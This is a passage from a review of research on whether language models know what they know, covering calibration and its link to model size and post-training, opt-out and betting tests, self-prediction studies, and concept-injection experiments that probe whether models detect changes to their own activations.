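In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that larger models assigned to their answers matched their accuracy more closely. The researchers also had each model answer open questions and then estimate the probability that its answer was true. Larger models also did better at this, and the estimates improved further when the researchers first showed the model several other answers it had produced to the same question.

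Most of these models were plain text predictors. Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards the answers people prefer, and these seemed badly calibrated. Later work found widespread overconfidence in assistants, and the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) lists this kind of training among the causes.

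Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the miscalibration caused by post-training with a single adjustment, called temperature scaling. For one probability, this means dividing the log-odds by a constant. If the constant is 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a confidence of 0.55 becomes 0.53. The adjustment doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so the new numbers separate right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as the old ones did. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves this for any adjustment that preserves the order. Post-training can therefore harm a model's calibration without making it worse at monitoring itself.

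Temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, answered 25.5% of a set of science questions correctly, but its stated confidence was high. The best temperature reduced its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.687 to 0.262. A method that can also shift every confidence downwards reduced it to 0.030.

Whether post-training harms sensitivity is less clear. Cacioli compared one model, Llama 3 8B, before and after post-training. He measured how much the model's token probabilities reduced the uncertainty about whether an answer was correct. On one set of trivia questions, they reduced it by 30% before post-training and 26% after. On another set, the reduction was 14.5% before and 15.7% after.

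### Better calibration without better monitoring

Shen tested 11 post-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the science results for one family, Qwen2.5. The last column gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and 1 means every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

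| Parameters | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |

Larger models are much better calibrated because their accuracy rises to match their stated confidence, which hardly changes. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. A program that printed "90%" after every answer would show nearly the same trend, with a calibration error of 0.56 at the smallest model's accuracy and 0.02 at the largest model's.

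Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, looked for the same problem in larger models by comparing pairs from three families, including Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on five tests. One of their methods weights right and wrong answers differently so that both models in a pair have the same accuracy. For example, if a large model gets 90% of questions right, a small one gets 60% right, and both always state 90% confidence, the large model's calibration error is 0 and the small model's is 0.3. The method matches the small model's accuracy by counting each of the large model's right answers as 0.67 (0.6/0.9) and each wrong answer as 4 (0.4/0.1). Both models then have an error of 0.3, as they should, because they always state the same confidence.

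After such corrections, the larger models' advantage shrank markedly. Depending on the setting, the model that had looked better calibrated lost its lead in 0% to 53% of comparisons. The reversals suggest that much of the advantage came from answering more questions correctly. In the example, "90%" was still an accurate figure for the large model's answers, and a user could rely on it.

### Sensitivity across sizes and generations

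Sensitivity also rises with accuracy, so the AUROC column should be compared with the values possible at each level of accuracy. In a two-choice task, a perfect self-rater would have an AUROC of about 0.71 when right 75% of the time and 0.86 when right 90% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because most of Shen's questions had more than two options, but the Qwen models fell far short of them. The rise to 0.655 probably includes some real gain in efficiency, because the 1.5-billion model's confidence was useless even though its accuracy allowed a higher AUROC. Larger models did not reliably show this gain. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of the science questions right with an AUROC of 0.509, although it reached 0.640 on the misconceptions.

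Even weak sensitivity can be useful. When the largest Qwen model answered only the 43.6% of misconception questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell from 21.5% to 14.2%.

Measuring efficiency directly requires meta-d′, and few studies of language models have used it properly. Cacioli argues that meta-d′ doesn't apply to open questions, because it needs a choice between two alternatives. Servajean and Servajean (2026) met this condition in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* by having GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, over at least 10,000 trials per task.

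Efficiency ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models used most, but not all, of the available evidence. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model. Its efficiency was also higher, but the researchers judged the difference inconclusive. A model can therefore perform much better than others while being little or no more efficient. The study did not compare sizes within a family, so it can't show how efficiency changes with scale.

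Models of similar size can also differ a great deal in how informative their confidence is. Cacioli tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that confidence removed twice as much uncertainty about correctness in the best model as in the worst. On one set of questions, the most accurate model had the least informative confidence. An earlier version of the paper had reported a perfect inverse relationship between accuracy and how informative confidence was. The relationship disappeared when Cacioli corrected an automatic scorer that had marked many long but correct answers as wrong, including 53% of one model's correct answers.

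In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. All the models were overconfident. Within the Llama and GPT families, newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Anthropic's Claude models improved, though most started from a lower level than several Llama and GPT models. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in both to prevent them from solving the task before predicting the result. Later models, or models allowed to reason, might do better.

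Reasoning does not always improve self-monitoring, however. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* describes a study by Sha and colleagues, limited to tasks with digits, in which long reasoning raised accuracy but made models worse at judging their answers. In some model families, the smallest reasoning models had the best metacognitive sensitivity. The survey finds that most research links size with better metacognition, but the evidence comes from few models, mainly small ones and commercial ones whose size is not public.

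### Opt-out tests and bets

A language model is trained on many examples of people expressing doubt, so its stated confidence may partly imitate what a person would write. Tests from animal research avoid this problem by rewarding subjects for using their confidence rather than asking them to report it. Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, gave an opt-out test to vision-language models, which process images as well as text, and to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. The systems could either decline a trial or try to tell two stimuli apart, with a reward for success and a penalty for failure. The researchers found "some limited evidence" that uncertainty influenced this choice. Like the dolphin that classified tones, the agents may only have learned which stimuli to avoid.

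In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) let models either answer a difficult question or hand it to a teammate whose record they had seen. The models had already taken a test in which they had to answer every question, which provided the forced trials missing from the experiment with jays.

Many models were more likely to keep questions they had answered correctly before. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, the correlation between a model's choice and its earlier success was never above 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Newer models tended to do better. Some models whose token probabilities are available used this information more than their success rates suggested, with correlations of up to almost 0.5.

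Signs of difficulty often predicted the choices at least as well as the models' own uncertainty did, but they could be misleading. For example, several models handed over questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at such questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used its teammate well enough for the pair to beat its better member, on two of the four sets of questions. Post-training may have hidden some ability, since OpenAI's models, especially GPT-5, nearly always chose to answer for themselves.

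In Ackerman's other game, a message told the model that its earlier answer, which it could not see, was wrong. The model had to work out what it would have written and then write something else. In a comparison condition, the message said only that the answer had been lost. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Further checks tested whether models were choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise. Three OpenAI models passed these checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions. One was the small GPT-4o mini, while several larger models from other companies failed, so size was not decisive.

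Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in turn. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. Each model could solve about half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures and began accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. But it had mainly become more cautious, and did not get better at predicting which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned almost nothing.

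The models bet sensibly given the confidence they stated, but that confidence was too high, so their decisions were worse than they could have been.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Anyone who knows the subject can judge whether an answer is likely to be right. A model's own habits are harder for outsiders to guess, so asking the model to predict them is a better test of privileged access. A correct prediction could still come from the question alone, or from knowledge about the model that training has stored in its parameters. The model could use that stored knowledge without examining its current state.

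Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) report in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the first model did better. Both models saw the same questions, so neither the questions nor facts stored from the shared data can explain the difference. The first model may have simulated itself by running the computation that would normally produce the behaviour and reporting the result. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access but deny that it requires a second-order representation, an internal state that represents something about another internal state. The first model's advantage was mainly limited to simple tasks.

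Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights. For example, a model choosing between flats might learn to count rent twice as heavily as daylight. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately. They couldn't have inferred the weights from the question, because the weights were random. But as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, stored knowledge can explain the result. The training that changed the models' choices may also have taught them a fact about themselves, much as a person can know he is bad with names without observing himself forget one.

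Song and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard, requiring a model's self-reports to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is needed because an outsider with a copy of the model can predict its behaviour perfectly by running it. They found that apparent successes can fail this test when inference from what an outsider can see is enough to explain them. The survey also describes work by Song and colleagues on models' knowledge of language, which likewise reached negative conclusions about introspection.

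*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models without training them to predict themselves. In one task, a model had to name a particular word of the answer it would give. In another, it had to identify which of several similar questions had led to an answer it had written. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021).

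The question alone can't fully explain this advantage, because the other models saw it too. But unlike the outsider in Binder and colleagues' experiment, those models had not studied the target's past behaviour. A model that assumed everyone answered as it did would be right about itself more often than about others, so stored habits could produce the advantage without any monitoring. The benchmark also gives no clear sign that size helps. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 66.7% on average, while Hermes 4, with 405 billion, scored 55.8%.

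Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict the verdict it would reach on an ethical dilemma after careful reasoning. Its prediction was closer to that verdict than its immediate answer was. They interpret this as evidence that the model has access to its future behaviour. But mentioning careful reasoning in the request may have led the model to weigh the dilemma more carefully. In a smaller model that the researchers could examine, the request spread attention more widely over the text.

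### Self-knowledge or knowledge of hard questions

Kadavath and colleagues recognised early on that a model trained to predict its own success might just be learning how hard each question is in general. To check, they compared two equally capable models trained on different text. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, which suggests a little self-knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no such advantage. A model trained on many models' right and wrong answers predicted other models' success as accurately as its own. It also did better than models trained only on their own answers.

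*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) may explain the conflict. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations as it read the question or a different model's. Across all the questions, the two kinds of classifier did about equally well in most comparisons. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. On those questions, a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's.

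Ashuach and colleagues therefore examined the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Classifiers that used a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in maths. This makes sense if the same problems are hard for similar models, but the models have retained different facts. The result shows only that the information is present in the activations, and a model's stated confidence might not reflect it.

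The researchers saw the same pattern in a model with 32 billion parameters, about four times as large as the others. Its activations also predicted other models' success better than the smaller models' activations did. Scale had improved its knowledge of which questions are hard, and this knowledge helps predict any model's success.

Larger models therefore seem to be better calibrated mostly because they are more accurate. Better knowledge of which questions are hard probably explains more of the remaining improvement than self-monitoring does, because outsiders can predict a model's success almost as well as its own activations can. Self-monitoring may add a little for facts that one model remembers and another doesn't. Nobody has yet measured whether this small contribution grows across a wide range of model sizes.

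## Whether language models can detect their own internal states

A model's confidence can be informative even if the model never consults its own internal state, because observers without access to that state can predict much of its success. A more direct test is to change the model's activations and see whether it reports the change. The experimenter knows the correct answer because they made the change, whereas someone who asks a person to explain a choice usually doesn't.

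### How concept injection works

In concept injection, a researcher adds to a model's activations a pattern that represents a known concept, then asks the model whether it detects anything. Lindsey (2026) introduced this test at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and tried it on nine Claude models.

Lindsey made the pattern for "bread" by giving the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recording its activations at one layer, just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for many other words, which removes whatever all such requests have in common. For example, if the layer had only three activations, with values of (5, 1, 2) for bread and an average of (2, 1, 3) for the other words, the resulting concept vector would be (3, 0, −1).

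The injection adds this vector to the residual stream, the running total that each layer updates:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is a token's activations at the chosen layer, v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection. At a strength of 2, the example adds (6, 0, −2) to every token from just before the question to the end of the reply. The text of the prompt stays the same.

The prompt tells the model that a researcher will plant a "thought" in its network on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Another language model grades the reply, which counts as a success only if it is coherent, says that there is an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the detection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model with an injected "bread" vector tends to talk about bread. If it mentioned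 bread first, it could infer from its own words that something was odd, as any reader could.

Trials without an injection measure the false-alarm rate. If a model outputs "yes" at the same 40% rate with and without an injection, its answers are no evidence that it can detect injections.

### What the Claude models reported

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the standard models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials, although the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Weak injections usually went undetected, and strong ones dominated the reply or turned it into nonsense. In one failed trial, the injected concept was the ocean, and Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

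Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the study, but among the other models, success was not closely related to capability. Post-training also affected the results. Anthropic had trained variants of the same models to avoid refusals. Some of these variants detected more injections, while others often claimed to detect injections on control trials.

Lindsey tested two simpler explanations. The first was that an injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, but the same vectors did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions. The second was that the model might claim a detection only because this gave it an opening to talk about the injected concept. However, the success rate was still 18% when the prompt invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing.

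Another experiment tested whether a model consults its earlier internal states without being asked to look for injected thoughts. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually called it an accident. But if he also injected "bread" into the activations before the forced reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Similarly, when researchers secretly reversed people's choices between faces, people accepted the reversed choices as their own and made up reasons for them.

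Injecting a different word did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the forced reply. The model therefore seems to compare what it wrote with a trace of what it was about to write, which is the kind of comparison error detection needs. The injection worked best at an earlier layer than in the "injected thought" test, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

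Lindsey sets four requirements for an introspective report. The report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, and the state's influence on the report must not pass through words the model has already written. The model must also internally represent the state as its own before describing it. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

### A default "no" and what switches it off

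In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weights Google model. They injected 500 concepts and distinguished detecting an injection from naming the concept. Naming it is less surprising, because a model with an injected "bread" vector is already more likely to write "bread". To detect the injection, the model has to assess whether its activations fit the context.

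Two kinds of component affect whether the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked if it detects an injection. Gates push it towards "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected, so "no" is the default answer. Evidence carriers, which sit in the layers just after the injection, each respond to a disturbance in a particular direction and reduce the gates' activity. When enough of them respond, the model can answer "yes".

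Interventions on the gates and evidence carriers support this account. Resetting the most important gates to their normal activity during an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their activity from trials with an injection into trials without one made the model claim to detect an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activity. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small group of them is essential.

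This mechanism is a functional architecture for detecting disturbances. It works from earlier layers to later ones within a single forward pass and needs no recurrence. Nobody designed it, and a comparison of three versions of Gemma 3 27B suggests that it develops mainly during post-training.

| Version | "Yes" with an injection | "Yes" without one |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining only | About 40% | 42.3% |
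| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training, with refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The pretrained model's output was "yes" about equally often in both conditions. To find the stage of training that changes this, Macar and colleagues tested successive public versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B. Training it to imitate example answers did not help. The ability appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the preferred answer in each pair over the other. The comparison within each pair seems to produce the ability, because training on the preferred answers alone did not. The subject of the answers mattered little, and no single subject area in the training data was essential.

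Post-training may teach assistants to deny having thoughts, which could hide detections. When the researchers removed a direction in the activations that normally leads the model to refuse requests, detection rose by 53 percentage points and false alarms by 7.3 (last row of the table).

It is less clear that the model became better at telling the two kinds of trial apart. With refusal removed, d′, which measures this ability, is about 1.8. With refusal intact, the false-alarm rate was too low to measure. If that rate was 1 in 1,000, d′ was already about 1.85, and removing refusal only made the model more likely to say "yes". If it was 1 in 100, d′ was about 1.1, and removing refusal did make the model better at telling the trials apart.

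A trained bias vector provides better evidence of hidden ability. The researchers trained this fixed list of numbers on 400 concepts, then added it at one layer on every trial. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. Because the vector is the same whether or not there is an injection, it can't distinguish the two cases by itself. The model must already have carried the information, and the vector helped that information reach the answer.

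### Signals that the answer denies

In human patients, error signals and awareness do not always occur together, and something similar may happen in language models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept into the model's activations while it processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. Since nothing was still disturbing its activations, the model could answer correctly only by using what it had stored from the earlier text.

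By default, the probability that the model answered "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to its intermediate layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% in layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three. The cause is unknown, though a mechanism like the gates in Gemma is plausible.

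A different prompt made much of the signal appear in the answer. When the prompt included a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and only 0.8% without one. Replacing the document with meaningless filler of the same length, while keeping the same question, had little effect.

This improvement did not require a correct understanding of the experiment. The model did about as well when falsely told that the researchers had retrained its weights. It did better still when asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". With that question and the meaningless filler, accuracy averaged 84% across trials with and without an injection. In Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, so results from a single prompt are a poor guide to what a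 model can detect.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the intermediate layers contained information about which concept they had injected. The model had to choose from a numbered list in shuffled order, so a bias toward writing "death" would not produce the right number. In the best condition, the layers carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, slightly more than it takes to narrow nine concepts down to three. "Programming" could be identified from the layers almost every time, but "cats" and "bread" never could. However, the model detected injections no better than chance in that same condition, so information about a concept can persist in a model without the model detecting that it was injected.

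*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* gives another reason not to treat every internal trace as monitoring. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the activations. Early in pretraining, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, exactly chance. By the end of pretraining, the model reached 89.6%.

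Some of the trace was present before training, since the classifier was right 37.2% of the time on a network with random weights. Attention carries a large disturbance to later tokens whether or not the network uses it, so a decodable trace shows only that monitoring is possible.

The pretrained OLMo model's success may be compatible with pretrained Gemma's failure because the sentence test always includes a disturbance, and the model only has to locate it. A model can pass without a sensible threshold for saying "yes", which may be much of what post-training provides. The result also depends on the layer. The same model's accuracy was 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues injected the disturbance at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

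### A general push towards "yes"

The most serious ordinary explanation is that an injection weakens the model's confidence in its default answer. If that answer is "no", the model will then look as though it has detected something. Lindsey used unrelated questions to try to rule this out, but counting "yes" answers may miss a large shift in the model's underlying scores for "yes" and "no".

Suppose an injection adds 3 to the log-odds of "yes". For "Is the Earth flat?", this might move the log-odds from −10 to −7, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.005% to 0.09%, a change too small for most experiments to detect. If the log-odds for the question about injected thoughts start at −1, the same shift raises the probability from 27% to 88%.

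*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post reporting tests of 14 open models, compares these underlying shifts directly. On average, injections pushed the models towards "yes" about equally on the detection question and on questions such as whether the Earth is flat, though individual models varied widely in both directions. When the question named a concept, the models leaned towards "yes" by similar amounts whether or not that concept was the one injected. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, likewise found that a general lean towards "yes" fully explained the apparent detections in the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

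Some evidence from larger models goes against this explanation. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily and injected the difference between them in each direction separately. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered a detection. That could not happen if one direction in the activations simply meant "yes". It could still happen if any disturbance weakens a confident "no", so the result refutes only the simpler version of the explanation.

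Asking a model to locate an injected concept avoids the problem of a general bias towards "yes", because that bias wouldn't help it pick the right position. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Gemma 3 12B named the right position on 66% of injected trials and correctly answered "none" on 88% of trials without an injection. Two smaller models were right on 54% and 44% of injected trials, well above the 10% expected from guessing among the positions. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, since the researchers kept only the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

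### Detecting a disturbance without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen claimed a detection in 54% of its usable replies and Llama in 32%. Neither gave a false alarm, though Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama only 50. Both were much worse at naming the concept, getting it right in at most 14% of replies at any layer.

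When the models named the wrong concept, they tended to give common, concrete and pleasant words that didn't resemble the injected concept. Qwen said "apple" in 74.8% of its wrong answers, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should have been closer to it, as someone who half remembers "violin" might say "cello".

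Lederman and Mahowald showed that they could change naming and detection separately. When they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often, at least for injections in the middle and later layers. The timing of the guesses fits this result, since wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply and correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The simplest explanation is that the model detects a disturbance, and the continuing injection gradually makes it write the right word.

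This changes how to interpret the original 20% success rate. To succeed, a model had to both detect something and name it correctly, but it may have produced the name without any self-monitoring. The models may be like the woman who knows that she chose a plumber but makes up the reason.

Detection also depended heavily on the setting. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" as often when asked about thoughts injected into a different model as when asked about itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two, it claimed in 29% of replies to feel that it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still tentatively conclude that such models can introspect, because Qwen reported its own injections more often than it agreed to these absurd claims, but they had to choose the layers where this was true.

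Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that concept information persists inside the model, which might suggest that the model can access the content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an effect can persist without the model recognising it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

### Privileged access and second-order representation

A model's report about itself can be accurate without being evidence of self-monitoring. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their word choices are. A model can often tell from a sentence it has just written whether its temperature was high or low. But Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this is not introspection in any useful sense. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that a different model reading the same sentence can guess the temperature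 just as well.

Singh and colleagues therefore require privileged access, and they also require a second-order representation. They illustrate the difference with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. The rule would often be right, and it has privileged access because the text alone would not reveal the change. But it lacks a second-order representation, because nothing in it represents the system's own state as a state.

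They applied these requirements to two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers use a model's activations to sort sentences into two groups, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the models or better, so success does not require the model to know its own activations. When Singh and colleagues made labels that did not follow the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. These tests therefore do not show even privileged access.

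Concept injection is a better test because the prompt is identical with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues accept that it meets the first requirement, but object that "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so the experiment can't show which one a model is reporting.

To separate them, they added trials that changed the prompt but not the activations. For example, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, but they often mistook these trials for injections. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish prompt manipulations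 from injections. The Claude models that Lindsey used were not available for this test.

This is strong evidence that the open models detect something general, and it fits the finding that Qwen2.5-Coder did just as well when the prompt misdescribed what the researchers had done. But the evidence doesn't show that the models lack access to their states. A person can notice that they are tense and wrongly blame coffee, and a model might similarly register an unusual state but mistake its cause. Singh and colleagues agree that identifying the cause is a separate ability from representing one's own state. They add that even a model that passed their harder test might do so without any second-order representation.

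Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection can also be introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report depends on the change, doesn't pass through the model's own words and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. As evidence for the last condition, they describe a mechanism found in each of three models. A group of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, influences whether the model reports any position, and one or two heads in a later layer help select which one.

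The researchers then combined activity from two trials, taking the first group's activity from a trial with an injection at one position and the later heads' activity from a trial with an injection at another. The model usually named the position from the later heads' trial. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal activity, the model tended to answer "none", even though the later heads still carried the location. Another part of the model therefore helps determine whether information about the disturbance is reported. This is more than a direct translation of the disturbance into a report, but a smoke alarm with an on-off switch also has two parts, so Singh and colleagues could reasonably ask for more.

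Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, proposes a less demanding requirement than a representation of one's own state. One part of the computation must read or summarise the state of another, so that the report represents a change in that state and does not merely result from it. Ferrara's experiment injected a disturbance at one site in an open model and found no detection once the design had removed more direct routes from the disturbance to the report. That null result covers only one site and scale, so it doesn't contradict the positive results elsewhere.

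These experiments all inject concepts into a model, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. A mechanism that responds to such artificial disturbances may have little to do with how a model reports its usual states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence that detecting disturbances and reporting usual states are related. Components that detect anomalies also helped a model report signals that arise without intervention, although the overlap was only moderate.

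### Looking for an honest report from the inside

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau tried to recognise a genuine self-report without checking whether it was true. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with randomly generated preferences. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and very little about its price. The training data contained only choices, but the researchers also asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature.

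The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the preferences shown by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but only at about 0.25 with the model's description of them. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers therefore had two versions of one model that chose similarly well but differed in how accurately they described their preferences.

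They then made 32 pairs of models by training each version a little further on a new character, and measured how much each small part of the new training contributed to the choices and to the self-reports. If a report comes from the same source as the choice it describes, the same parts should matter for both. The similarity between the two patterns of contributions averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36.

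In the models that reported accurately, both choices and reports depended most on layer 38. In the others, reports also depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49. A report formed at layer 38 can't use information that first appears at layer 49, because signals move only from earlier layers to later ones within a run. Confining the training to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a smaller, 40-layer model made its self-reports markedly more accurate. Reliable self-report may therefore depend partly on which layers store what a model has learned, even when its size and architecture stay the same.

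The method can't yet be used to judge an individual model, because the two groups' scores overlap. All the accurate reporters also came from the version with longer training, so some of the difference could reflect that training rather than accuracy. More importantly, the preferences were stored facts rather than passing states. Atkinson and colleagues have evidence that a report and a choice can share a cause, but not that the model monitors the choice as it happens or has a second-order representation of it.

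Together with concept injection, this shows that an altered state inside a language model can cause a report about that state. The reports are unreliable, because changing the prompt, or the layer or strength of the injection, can make them appear or disappear. In open models, they mostly convey that something is unusual, with little about what or why. Whether this counts as introspection depends on whether introspection requires a second-order representation, and no experiment has yet demonstrated one. Users would most like to know when a model is about to give a wrong answer, but no one has shown that the components that detect an injected concept, such as "bread", also respond in that situation.

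## Model size, training and recurrence compared

The models that detect injected concepts differ in size, training and design, often in all three at once. An experiment can show which of these matters only if it changes one and holds the other two fixed. Lindsey's comparison of nine Claude models can't separate them, because Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes and their training also differs. Open models allow better comparisons, although few of these change only one factor.

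### Larger models in the same family

The most direct evidence about size comes from *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, a July 2026 paper that tested three Llama and three Gemma models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. The researchers used two tests in which a tendency to answer "yes" doesn't help. In the localisation test, they injected a concept into one of several sentences and asked the model which one. In the strength comparison, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, such as 7 and 3, and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, so a model that always chose the first sentence would score 50%.

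On the strength comparison with abstract concepts, the three Gemma models scored about 85%, 90% and 95%, from smallest to largest. On localisation with five sentences, where guessing gives 20%, the smallest Llama model did no better than chance, while the models with 3 and 8 billion parameters scored about 65% and 88%. Scores generally rose with model size, though larger models did not win every comparison.

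These scores look far better than the 20% success rate of the best Claude models, but the tasks are different. The strength comparison always includes an injection, so the model doesn't have to decide whether one has happened, and it doesn't have to name the concept either.

Signal detection theory shows that the same sensitivity can produce very different scores depending on the form of the question. An observer with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.47 chooses correctly 85% of the time when asked which of two sentences contains a signal. When asked about one sentence at a time, with a threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same observer reports only 20% of the signals.

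The scores for the six models also come from each model's best layer and strength. In the paper's later training experiment, the Llama models on average across all settings found the right sentence out of ten on 9.6%, 14.4% and 16.8% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing. At their best settings, the two larger models scored 100%, which is higher than their scores on the easier version with five sentences. The peak scores therefore seem to depend heavily on details of the test.

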